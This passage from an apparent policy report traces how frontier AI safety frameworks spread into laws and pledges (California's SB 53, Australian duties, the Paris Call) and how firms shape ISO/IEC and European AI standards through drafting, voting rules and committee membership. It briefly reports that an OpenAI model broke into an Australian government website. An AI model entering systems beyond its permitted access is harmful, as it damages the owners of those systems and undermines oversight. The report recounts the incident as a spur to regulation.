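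Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, while several technology trade groups opposed it. Anthropic already published a framework, so the law required relatively little change from it, but the law also obliged competitors to publish one.

### Australia and the Paris Call

On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced that it would legislate safety duties for frontier AI companies. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, lists six duties. Companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and respond to new standards. A new regulator would enforce the duties. The government has not yet defined a frontier company, a serious risk or the penalties, and the announcement does not specify whether frameworks must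 contain risk thresholds.

In July, the Australian government promised national AI standards in *AI in Australia's interests* (Prime Minister of Australia). In September, the public learned that an OpenAI model had broken into an Australian government website. The breach explains much of the urgency, but not the earlier decision to have standards. *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reports that a government review of the breach proposed a criminal offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm.

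The six duties match recommendations that a parliamentary committee sent the prime minister on 12 October. One senator feared political interference, and AAP's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the letter. The committee's final report, described in Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), went further than the announcement by recommending embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. This closely resembles the arrangement Anthropic had begun to use. Draft legislation should follow in early 2027, according to ASPI's *Australia passes its Digital Duty of Care law* (2026).

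The day before Australia's announcement, French president Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The preamble in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the Seoul commitments, but the call omits their risk thresholds. In the full text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms that can shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. They do not say what level of risk would lead them to shut a model down. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", in line with their existing practices.

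Governments and companies also agreed to work towards a common framework for evaluation, publish results in a standard format and share warnings of serious incidents. The signatories promised to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, a commitment that could become demanding if those authorities set strict ones. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary took part in the meeting.

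The published lists of signatories conflict. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states and ten companies. The Dutch government's version from the next day adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits one company, Sakana AI. The additions may be new endorsements, which the declaration allowed. But leaders of those three states were already at the meeting, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, so the Dutch list may include states that attended but did not sign. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister supported cooperation but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways.

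The table follows the duty through the six texts.

| Text | Kept | Weakened or left out | Added | Signed or supported | Refused, opposed or absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company frameworks, 2023 | Starting point | – | Thresholds set in advance, with a pause or a bar on release | Anthropic, OpenAI | Most developers had no framework |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Thresholds; no development or deployment in the extreme case | No common level and no enforcement | Public explanation; input from home governments | 16 companies, including Google, Meta and Zhipu AI | DeepSeek |
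| EU Code, safety chapter, 2025 | Thresholds; proceed only if risk is acceptable | Company still judges what is acceptable | Reports to a regulator; outside evaluation, with exceptions | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI | Meta |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Published thresholds and safeguards | No duty to stop | Legal duty to follow the framework; incident reports; fines | Anthropic | Several trade groups |
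| Australian proposals, November 2026 | Published frameworks | Thresholds and stopping not mentioned | Mandatory independent evaluation; regulator with penalties | Government; parliamentary committee's early advice | No signature required |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Disclosure of risks; reference to Seoul | No thresholds | Shutdown mechanisms; shared warnings | Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and others; six or nine states | Google, Meta, United States, China |

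Acharya's argument explains these changes better than simple copying does. The EU fitted the duty into its system of product regulation and had the reports sent to a regulator. California, where the stricter bill had failed, made it a transparency requirement. France needed a text that many governments and companies would sign quickly, so it settled for general promises. The expectation that developers publish a framework has spread and become legally binding in some places, but the duty to stop has spread less successfully.

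The norm has not reached Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point, which would take a third of the 193 UN members, or 65 states. The EU's 27 members, the six non-EU states on the longer Paris list and Australia total 34, or about 18%, and this count is generous because the Paris Call contains no thresholds. The US federal government and China, the most obvious critical states, are both missing. California's law partly fills the gap because it covers most of the leading American developers. Publishing a framework is now close to routine among those companies.

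Who should set the thresholds is still disputed. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of any definition of unacceptable harms and risks first among the gaps in British safeguards. The MPs found that companies apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the MPs want ministers to decide which risks society should accept and a regulator to have the power to stop a deployment. The proposal would take away a power that every text in the table either leaves with developers or does not address.

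### ISO standards in Eswatini

Norms about AI risk also spread through formal standards, including to countries with almost no AI industry. On 27 October 2026, the Eswatini Standards Authority and AICE Africa, a company that supplies AI governance expertise, launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Mbabane. According to allAfrica, the centre plans to draw on two SC 42 documents, the management-system standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the guidance on managing AI risk in ISO/IEC 23894.

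The centre will begin with the authority's own operations, including an AI platform for its certification and inspection work. It would then train auditors and regulators, and later open a laboratory to test AI systems. The partners may eventually offer certification, but they first need validated test methods, qualified staff and accreditation. The laboratory was only a proposal at the launch, so the case shows that the partners intend to use the standards but provides little evidence yet of the standards' effect.

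The report names no AI developer among the partners. AICE Africa's chief executive, John Kamara, said the aim was to rely less on outside institutions to evaluate the AI used in Africa. Coercion is therefore an unlikely explanation, and emulation fits better, perhaps with some competition for certification business. The WTO rule on international standards also gives a small country a reason to start from ISO's texts, which save it from having to write its own.

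The laboratory is also meant to take account of African languages, data, infrastructure and social conditions. This would affect how the centre tests a system, but it would not change the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 wrote. Multinationals that helped to draft the standard could therefore influence practice in Eswatini without an office or a lobbyist there.

Like the frontier duty, ISO/IEC 42001, which reaches Eswatini by this route, requires an organisation to set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks but lets the organisation choose them. The standard covers only processes, so a bank in Mbabane could be certified for how it handles a customer-service chatbot even if nobody in the country had examined the underlying model.

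### Whether the firms caused the spread

Governments may have copied the duty from companies, but the order of events doesn't prove it. Governments may have wanted such a rule anyway and asked companies to write it down, or both may have taken it from the same researchers.

The best evidence that companies shaped these norms is that AI pledges and laws mostly let developers decide what level of safety is good enough, as the first company frameworks did. In medicines or aviation, public authorities usually decide this. Having a policy already written could plausibly explain the companies' influence. Kris Shrishak, who took part in European standard-setting, says in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* that drafting often starts with an empty page, so those who already have a policy can shape the draft. He was describing formal standards committees, but the same advantage would exist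 wherever officials have little time and few models to work from.

But companies did not control the result. OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, three months before the EU Code appeared, yet the Code kept the rule that a developer may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. Meta's refusal to sign the Code also shows that companies got less than they wanted from the EU. Their influence is easier to see in the proposals that failed, such as the compulsory assessment of discrimination and California's first bill, than in the thresholds that survived.

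Some of the evidence that government demand led companies to publish safety frameworks predates the first framework. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test models before release. In September, Britain's technology secretary asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, and Anthropic's policy appeared the same month. Governments then convened the Seoul summit and set its deadline. Australia announced its safeguards after an OpenAI model had entered one of the country's own websites, and The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) connects the announcement with wider unease about such incidents. But the White House commitments contained no thresholds, so government pressure explains why companies had to publish safety policies more fully than it explains what those policies contained.

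Shared expertise explains the content well. METR says it introduced the idea of the frameworks, and the research behind it is older. In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Shevlane and colleagues, argued that tests for dangerous capabilities should inform decisions about training and deployment. Its authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and the organisation that METR grew out of. Bengio, one of its authors, later chaired part of the EU drafting, and his organisation LawZero supported the Paris Call. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair for the EU Code and a lead writer of the report behind SB 53.

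The overlap extends to campaigns for stricter rules. The Global Call for AI Red Lines urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on binding limits that build on the companies' voluntary commitments. Its *Individual Signatories* list includes the founder of Zhipu AI and Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI, who also signed the Paris Call. So the experts connected companies with governments, but they were not independent of the companies, since some of the most important ones were employees. This makes it hard to separate the expert explanation for the spread of safety norms from the corporate one.

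Present evidence suggests that a small group of researchers inside and outside the companies supplied the idea, Anthropic and OpenAI put it into a usable form, and governments did most to spread it. There is good evidence that the companies shaped what spread, but the claim that they caused the spread is too strong.

Better records could change this judgement. An Anthropic draft that predates the British request would weaken the case that the demand came from government, while correspondence showing that officials asked for thresholds would strengthen it. The negotiating drafts of the Seoul commitments would show who proposed the promise not to develop or deploy, and whether any company tried to remove it. The missing minutes of the EU workshops would show the same for the Code. Comparing the wording of the documents would also help, but only for unusual phrases, because ordinary terms such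 as "risk threshold" could have come from anywhere.

Cases in which the three groups disagree would be more informative than more cases in which they agree, and Australia may soon provide one. If its bill lets companies set their own thresholds, all three explanations remain possible. If the government sets the limits over the companies' objections, the corporate explanation will fit Australia badly. Embedded evaluators are harder to interpret, because Anthropic already uses them and researchers outside the companies have long wanted better access. The submissions to the committee would be useful evidence, especially on whether its members had the idea before Anthropic adopted it.

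## How a formal standard is made and where a firm can affect it

Only national standards bodies vote in ISO and the IEC, so a company that wants to shape an AI standard has to act through one or more of those bodies, an organisation that works with the committee, or the people who draft the text. In May, ISO (2026) announced that a single set of procedural rules would replace the separate rules of ISO, the IEC and JTC 1, their joint committee on information technology. The new rules took effect on 5 October 2026 and apply to SC 42, which is part of JTC 1.

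### From proposal to publication

The ISO/IEC Directives (2026) divide a project into stages. "Participating members" are the national bodies that have agreed to take an active part in a committee.

| Stage | Document | Time allowed | What the project needs to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | 12-week ballot, or 8 weeks if the chair agrees | Two-thirds of participating members' votes, and experts from at least five of those countries |
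| Preparatory | Working draft | No fixed period | Consensus in the working group |
| Committee | Committee draft | 8 to 16 weeks for comments | Consensus, as judged by the chair |
| Enquiry | Draft International Standard | 12-week vote | A two-part majority, explained below |
| Approval | Final draft | 6-week vote | The same majority |

The ballots and the shortest comment period total 38 weeks (12 + 8 + 12 + 6), and drafting takes most of the remaining time. ISO and the IEC cancel a project that does not reach the approval stage within 36 months, or 48 with an extension. ISO/IEC 42001 took about 38 months from approval of its project plan to publication. The time limit may help a project's opponents, who could try to prolong objections until it expires.

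A company cannot propose a standard in its own name, but it can persuade a national body to do so or work through an organisation with "category A" liaison status, which may propose new work. These organisations must be non-profits with members from around the world or a broad region. ISO lists MLCommons as a category A liaison to SC 42, so its member companies could try to bring one of its benchmarks to the committee. SC 42's secretariat, which the American standards body ANSI runs, may also make proposals.

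Whoever proposes a standard must nominate a project leader and try to supply a first draft. Writing that draft is probably where a well-staffed company can gain most for its effort, because everyone else then comments on the structure and definitions it chose. The proposal still has to pass a ballot. A country that votes against it must give a reason, or its vote does not count.

A working group then develops the draft. National bodies and liaison organisations appoint its experts, who formally act in a personal capacity even if a company pays their salaries. A company's employee may also become the project leader, the editor or the convenor, who runs the group. Convenors serve terms of up to three years and can be reappointed any number of times. People in all three posts must set aside their national positions, though their employer may well be a more likely source of bias than their country.

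The editor must follow the group's instructions, but also has to turn a loose agreement into sentences. In a standard, "shall" creates a requirement, while "should" only makes a recommendation. An editor who prefers the weaker word can put it in the draft and leave others to object.

A committee may limit how many experts each country sends. If the limit were three, a company with staff in one country could fill at most three seats, while one with subsidiaries in ten could in theory fill thirty. Working groups decide by consensus, so the extra seats are not extra votes, but they do make a company's objection look international. A frontier developer with no standards staff has less access. The convenor may invite a guest to two meetings, after which the guest must join through a national body or a liaison organisation.

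At the committee stage, national bodies comment on the draft. Each has a mirror committee that decides its country's position and vote. Where national rules allow, a multinational can join several mirror committees through its subsidiaries and submit the same comment through each.

The chair of SC 42, Wael Diab, decides when the members have reached consensus. ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leaders have considerable discretion because they judge whether an opposing group counts as important, and even sustained opposition is not a veto. If the chair is in doubt, a two-thirds vote of the participating members can settle the matter, and the losing side can appeal.

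### Bringing a finished text

A company can skip most of these stages if it already has a published document. Until October 2026, JTC 1 had two shortcuts, the "fast track" and the Publicly Available Specification (PAS) route. Both let approved outside organisations submit an existing specification for a vote without redrafting it in a working group.

A single adoption process has replaced them. The secretariat, any participating member or a category A liaison organisation may propose a document from any source, if the owner consents. An organisation such as a consortium can also apply to become a "Recognized Submitter" for two years, with five-year extensions. In both cases, two-thirds of the participating members who vote must agree to start the process before the document goes to the enquiry vote. The owner keeps the copyright in its original version and may remain responsible for maintaining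 the standard.

The Frontier Model Forum could seek to become a submitter for SC 42, or a sympathetic national body could propose one of the Forum's reports. Either would be a quicker way for frontier developers to turn their testing practices into a formal standard than learning to work in committees. They would have to accept ISO and IEC policies on patents and copyright, and persuade countries that may not want American companies' practices as a world standard.

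### How many countries can block a draft

The enquiry draft goes to all national bodies, including those outside the committee. It passes if it meets both conditions:

- At least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour.
- No more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative.

Abstentions do not count. Neither do negative votes without technical comments.

SC 42 has about 45 participating members. If all of them vote and nobody else does, 12 negative votes are more than a quarter of the total and block the draft, even though 33 members, or 73%, support it. If 15 abstain, only 30 votes count, and 8 negatives are enough.

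A company that opposes a draft does not have to win over every mirror committee it sits on, because ISO and IEC encourage national bodies to abstain when they have no national consensus. If the company prevents consensus in a country that would otherwise have voted yes, and that country abstains, the company needs fewer negative votes elsewhere. A supporter of the draft can use the same rule to turn a no into an abstention. If one of the 12 opponents in the first example abstains, 11 of the 44 remaining votes are negative, which is exactly a quarter, and the draft passes.

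Countries outside the committee can also change the result, because ISO counts their votes in the second condition even if they took no part in developing the standard. In the first example, three extra votes in favour would make the negatives 12 out of 48, again exactly a quarter. If many more outsiders voted yes, only the first condition could block the standard, and opponents would need 16 of the 45 participating members to vote no, which would hold support among those members to 64%.

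The requirement for technical comments favours national bodies with specialists. If two of the 12 opponents sent no comments, the count would be 10 negatives out of 43, or 23%, and the draft would pass. A company can help a small national body write these comments. But blocking a draft at full turnout takes a dozen countries, which is hard for one company to arrange without allies, and getting a draft through against organised opposition is even harder.

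### Microsoft's Office Open XML

Office Open XML is the file format behind Microsoft Office documents. When Microsoft sought ISO and IEC approval for it, a rival format, OpenDocument, was already an ISO/IEC standard, and some governments had begun to prefer open formats. Microsoft wrote the specification and submitted it to Ecma International, an industry association. Other companies took part in the work there, and Ecma then published the specification as an Ecma standard. In December 2006, Ecma used its category A liaison status to submit the text to JTC 1 under the fast track.

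The first ballot closed on 2 September 2007. ISO's release, reproduced in Cover Pages' *Ballot Close on ISO/IEC DIS 29500* (2007), reported that the draft had failed both conditions. The following spring, ISO (2008) announced that the draft had passed after national bodies had a chance to change their votes.

| Condition | Required | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members' votes in favour | At least 66.7% | 53% | 75% |
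| Negative share of all votes | No more than 25% | 26% | 14% |

Microsoft's *Strong Global Support for Open XML as It Enters Final Phase* (2007) presented the first result more favourably, counting 51 members in favour, or 74% of the qualified votes. Those figures imply about 69 votes, 18 of them negative. With one fewer negative vote, Open XML would have met the second condition. The bigger problem was that support among the participating members fell well short of two-thirds.

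National bodies had sent 3,500 comments with their votes. JTC 1 removed duplicates, which left just over 1,000 issues for a five-day meeting in Geneva in February 2008, or about 200 a day. Delegates discussed the issues that national bodies considered priorities, such as accessibility and date formats, and voted on the rest. National bodies then had 30 days to change their positions. ISO said the result changed because the revisions had led enough national bodies to withdraw or reverse their disapproval.

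Critics suspected that the voting membership had changed as well as the text. In *ooXML*, a message to an Internet Society mailing list, Leenaars (2007) counted 14 negative votes among the "original 30 members" of JTC 1 and wondered how many more countries would join before February. JTC 1 had 41 participating members by the time of the first ballot. If his count is right, at most 16 of the original 30 members, or 53%, could have voted for the draft, so it would have failed even without the new members. His figures do not show why the other countries joined or whether Microsoft had encouraged them.

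The evidence is stronger in Sweden. A group of companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the Swedish committee just before it voted in favour. A Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing support in connection with joining and voting. Microsoft acknowledged the message and called it a mistake, but said the employee had retracted it and it had not affected the outcome. The Swedish standards body annulled the vote, but its reason was that one company had voted more than once. This left Sweden without a position. The draft would still have failed with a Swedish yes, because 18 of 70 votes, or 25.7%, would have been negative.

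In Norway, the chair of the national committee, Steve Pepper, protested to ISO that the country had voted yes in 2008 although most of his committee was opposed. Standards Norway replied that the committee had not reached consensus, so the decision fell to its own management. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the standard's approval. The ISO and IEC management boards rejected the appeals, and the standard was published in November 2008.

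Microsoft clearly controlled where the text started, and using Ecma's liaison status let it avoid building the draft in a JTC 1 working group. Microsoft's effect on the final vote is harder to establish, because the revisions could have satisfied some countries while lobbying moved others, and the published percentages cannot separate the two. The Swedish case shows that a company's partners could quickly change a national committee, but not that this happened in enough countries to decide the international result.

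The same rescue would be harder today. Before the adoption process can start, two-thirds of the participating members who vote must agree to it, a level of support that Office Open XML did not have in September 2007. If the document then fails the enquiry vote, the adoption process ends. Work on the document can continue only through the ordinary procedure, provided the submitter allowed for this at the start and the members still support the work.

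### How ISO and IEC texts enter Europe

A text agreed in SC 42 can become a European standard with little or no change. Agreements between ISO and CEN, and between the IEC and CENELEC, let the European bodies vote on a draft in parallel with the international ballot or adopt the finished standard later. The European version has the prefix "EN ISO/IEC". National members of CEN and CENELEC must publish it as a national standard and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it.

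When European bodies adopt an international standard, a multinational can avoid a second negotiation. A definition it helped secure in SC 42 may be adopted in dozens of European countries without anyone there drafting an alternative. If the Europeans write a separate text, the definition has to be negotiated again in a committee where American and Chinese national bodies have no vote, although American and Chinese companies can still take part through their European subsidiaries.

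An adopted standard brings the presumption of conformity only if the Commission has requested and cited it. A standard written for this purpose normally contains an annex that matches its clauses to the law, such as Annex ZA in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025). SC 42 writes for the whole world and has no reason to follow one region's legal wording, so JTC 21 has to decide in each case whether to adapt the international text or write its own.

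The committee has done both. When the draft of EN 18286 reached the enquiry stage, the blogger adamleonsmith called it "home-grown" in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* and noted that it had overtaken ISO/IEC 24970. That text, on the logging of AI systems, was moving through the European and international procedures together. JTC 21 has since also issued its own draft on logging.

### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

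ISO/IEC 42001 looked like an easy way to meet the quality-management requirement in Article 17 of the AI Act. It was already finished, auditors had begun to certify companies against it, and a company that sold in many countries could have used one management system everywhere. Those in JTC 21 who wanted to adopt it could also argue that Europe should not duplicate international work. Companies that already had certificates or were about to get them, including the large cloud providers, had the most to gain from its adoption.

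The main objection was that ISO and the Act define "risk" differently. ISO's general standard on risk management defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the objectives of the organisation using the standard. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

Suppose a lender's AI system wrongly rejects 200 applicants a year. Each rejection costs the lender €50 in lost profit, or €10,000 in total, and correcting the system would cost €100,000, so the lender has no financial reason to correct it. But if each rejected applicant loses €2,000 by borrowing elsewhere on worse terms, the applicants lose €400,000 in total, and the correction is worth making once their losses are counted. A fine or bad publicity could bring the lender's costs closer to the applicants' losses,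 but only if someone discovers the error.

ISO/IEC 42001 addresses such harm more than its critics sometimes imply. It requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems may affect individuals and society, and to consider the results when it assesses risk. The organisation still decides how much weight to give them and what level of risk it will accept. That is reasonable for a voluntary standard, but it makes the standard much less suitable as proof that a company has met a law meant to protect other people from the company's decisions.

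The two texts also have different purposes. A slide presentation by BSI (2026) described EN 18286 as "regulation-born", with a structure that follows Article 17 instead of the usual pattern for management systems. BSI compared Article 17 with ISO/IEC 42001 and the general quality-management standard ISO 9001, and found that neither standard supplies the compliance strategy the Article requires. That strategy must include how the provider will have its system assessed against the law. BSI sells services connected with these standards, but anyone can check its comparison against the texts.

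JTC 21 therefore wrote EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's 2025 draft included an annex on estimating risk and impact on "affected persons", which directly answers the main objection. The consumer organisation ANEC had experts on the project from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

The supporters of ISO/IEC 42001 still got part of what they wanted. Another annex maps the European text to the international one, and the law firm CMS concluded that most organisations could adapt their existing systems rather than rebuild them. ISO/IEC 42001 is also being adopted separately as a European standard. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* lists it as a draft, and the software vendor Lumenova AI (2025) refers to a 2026 European edition. A company can therefore use ISO/IEC 42001 for the organisation as a whole and EN 18286 for its duties as a provider.

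EN 18286 appeared about 15 months after the original deadline of April 2025. Writing a new text must have taken longer than adopting a finished one, so the dispute probably caused part of the delay. It cannot have caused all of the delay, because the standards on other subjects are even later. Adopting the finished text might also have failed at the last step, if the Commission had refused to cite a standard that did not match the Act.

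It is difficult to establish how far particular companies drove the attempt to use ISO/IEC 42001. ISO standards credit a committee rather than named editors, so the published text does not show who worked on the wording or who employed them. The same problem exists in Europe. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency and inclusiveness when Europe adopts AI standards, after a complaint called for the joint committees' minutes and working documents to be made public. Those records would show which experts supported the international text, and whether companies with certificates argued for it more often than others.

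### The European standards in late 2026

EN 18286 gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). CEN and CENELEC had first called it harmonised less than three months earlier.

The legal effect of the citation is in some doubt. The European Commission's amended request describes a presumption of conformity with Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which set requirements for the AI system. EN 18286 mainly covers Article 17, which sets a duty for the provider. adamleonsmith wrote that the standard was intended to provide a presumption for Article 17 too. A national authority would find it awkward to reject a quality system built to a standard that the Commission requested and cited, but the difference between the articles could matter if a case reached court.

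The texts on logging (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*, 2026) and cybersecurity (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18282*, 2026) were still drafts in July. According to a page on Longterm Wiki, the exceptional measures of October 2025 were meant to speed up standards due in the last quarter of 2026 by letting CEN and CENELEC publish a draft without a separate formal vote if national bodies approve it at the enquiry stage.

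Skipping the formal vote makes the enquiry more important. A company or consumer group that misses the enquiry, or whose comments are not accepted afterwards, may have no later ballot in which to stop the text. Large companies with staff who follow every draft are likely to cope better than small firms and charities, though everyone gains if the standards are ready before the law applies.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as lifts to 2 August 2028. Providers in the first group would otherwise have had to comply from 2 August 2026, ten weeks before the Commission cited any standard. They now have almost 14 months from the citation of EN 18286 to put a quality system in place, but less time for subjects whose final texts have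 yet to appear.

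## Who has influence in AI standards committees and how it is measured

A company influences a standard if the committee agrees on a different text than it would have without the company. Suppose a committee must decide how often a provider retests an AI system. A consumer group wants a test every three months, a large company wants one every twelve, and the committee settles on nine. If the committee would have chosen six months without the company, the company moved the result by three months. If the other members wanted nine anyway, the company had no influence, even though the result is close to what it asked for. A company can also influence a standard without getting what it wanted. If it asks for twelve months and the committee chooses six, but would have chosen three without the company, the company still moved the result by three months.

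Researchers cannot observe what a committee would have produced without a particular member, so they measure influence indirectly. They count members, find out who does the work, ask insiders who has influence, or compare what each side asked for with the final text. Head counts include members who never speak, and active members may spend years on clauses that nobody disputes. Insiders see more, but many of them favor one side.

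### Counting the members of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of who sits on JTC 21. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory tried to reconstruct one from LinkedIn profiles and other public pages. It found 143 people who said they took part or whom others described as taking part. Of these, 78 (55%) worked for companies (54) or consultancies (24), 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) came from civil society. The other 29 were outside these groups.

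More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had only one person on the committee. Nearly a quarter worked for American firms. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each, Amazon had two and Google at least one. All four people from Chinese companies worked for Huawei. Microsoft's employees made up less than 3% of the people identified, so any claim that the company has great influence needs evidence other than how many employees it has on the committee.

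Corporate Europe Observatory's count is incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the campaigners missed 57, and the share from companies and consultancies would be 39% if none of the missing experts belonged to that group and 68% if all of them did. Consultants are probably easier to find on LinkedIn than civil servants, because they can win clients by mentioning their committee work. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, saw no reason to expect a bias in who advertises their membership.

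How consultants are counted matters even more. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025. In the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" accounted for more than half of the experts. A year earlier, the Commission had accepted that industry had the majority.

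These findings may be compatible. If the 24 consultants in the campaigners' sample count as independents, 89 of the 143 people in it, or 62%, work outside companies. The Commission did not explain how the questionnaire classified consultants or how many people answered it, and only people with access to the committee's online platform can open the results. The task group's subject was inclusiveness, which may have made civil-society members more likely to reply.

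Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with industry because its sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to join national committees in countries where the companies have no office. Consultants do not have to declare their clients publicly, so outsiders cannot check this. Some presumably work for small firms or public bodies, so a count will misclassify some consultants whether or not it groups them with industry.

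### Membership of the national committees

A few national standards bodies publish the membership of their mirror committees, and these lists are better evidence than LinkedIn profiles. The table gives Corporate Europe Observatory's figures.

| Committee | Members counted | Industry | Academic | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (partial sample) | 143 | 55%, including consultancies | 16% | 9% |
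| France | – | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2% (two people) |
| Netherlands | 52 | 58% (30 members) | – | Fewer organisations than Philips has branches on the committee |

Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM sat on both the French and British committees, and Google and Meta sat on the British one. Civil society had a smaller share in France and Britain than in the JTC 21 sample, which puts it at a disadvantage because the national committees control the votes. But three countries are too few to describe Europe, and bodies that publish their membership may differ from those that don't.

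The American committee decides the US position in SC 42. An April 2024 copy of its member list, on INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* page, names 42 participants. They include Microsoft, IBM, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia and Futurewei, Huawei's American research company. They also include five federal agencies, two universities and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. The list counts organisations rather than people, so its proportions can't be compared with the European ones.

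Google and Meta are not on the American list, although both had people on the British committee. Someone who looked for American companies only in the American delegation would miss two of the largest AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the American list either.

Less is public about SC 42 as a whole. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that the committee's chair was a vice-president of Huawei's research arm, and that the convenors of its working groups included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia and a consultant who had spent 17 years at Microsoft. People in these posts change jobs, so this holds only for that date. An American organisation ran the secretariat while a Huawei executive held the chair, which shows why nationality is a poor guide to whose interests a committee serves.

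Sources who knew both committees told the campaigners that almost all participants at the international level came from Big Tech. Given the American list, this is hard to accept as a description of the membership, but it may be closer to the truth about the people who do most of the work.

### Who does the work

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts. Some wrote standards in formal bodies, some worked for competing organisations such as consortia, and others used the standards in companies or government. The mix was sensible because people who make standards tend to see more need for them than others do. One interviewee said that some of these people see every problem as one for ISO to solve.

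A sample chosen for variety helps researchers discover how influence might work, but it can't show how common an opinion is. The researchers report that "multiple interviewees" thought certain large companies had significant influence, but readers can't turn that into a percentage. The study's main question was also whether standards could make language models fairer, not which company had changed which text.

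One interviewee described people whom large technology companies pay very well to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil-society experts struggle to find five hours. If those figures were accurate, a committee with ten people from each group would look balanced in a head count, but the companies' staff would supply 800 of its 850 weekly hours, or 94%. The 80-hour figure is probably an exaggeration, but even at 40 hours the companies' share would be 89%.

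Other insiders described a similar imbalance. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. Someone from a non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process, which is more than half the time ISO and the IEC normally allow for a project to reach its approval stage. Interviewees also said members from the Global South often abstained because they participated less in the discussions.

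Some large companies place experts in several national committees, as Roberts and Ziosi heard. An expert quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory watched people from seven countries express similar views, then realised that they all had the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, saw an employee from one country defend a comment by a colleague from another. The practice is credible because two separate investigations describe it, but they may share some sources, since few experts are active and most interviewees are anonymous.

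An editor controls a standard's wording more directly than an ordinary member does. Corporate Europe Observatory identified the editors of seven of the ISO/IEC standards that JTC 21 was considering. Six of the seven (86%) represented companies, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM. That is well above industry's share in any of the head counts, but one different editor would change the figure by 14 points.

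Large companies do not hold all the important posts in Europe. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, convenes the JTC 21 working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the main subjects of the AI Act standards. However, Microsoft's national standards officers regularly headed at least three countries' delegations.

Much of the drafting has since moved to a smaller group. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the two bodies asked JTC 21 to form a small team of already-active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the texts for information and final comments. Choosing experienced people made sense when time was short, but it also favoured those who already had the resources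 to be active. The names and employers of the team's members would be better evidence of influence than a complete list of JTC 21's members.

The American member list fits what Roberts and Ziosi heard, which was that OpenAI and several other developers were absent. These companies may still benefit from the committees' work, because Microsoft and Amazon own stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic and share some of their interests. Such a benefit would be luck rather than influence if the companies did nothing to change the text.

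### From activity to changes in the text

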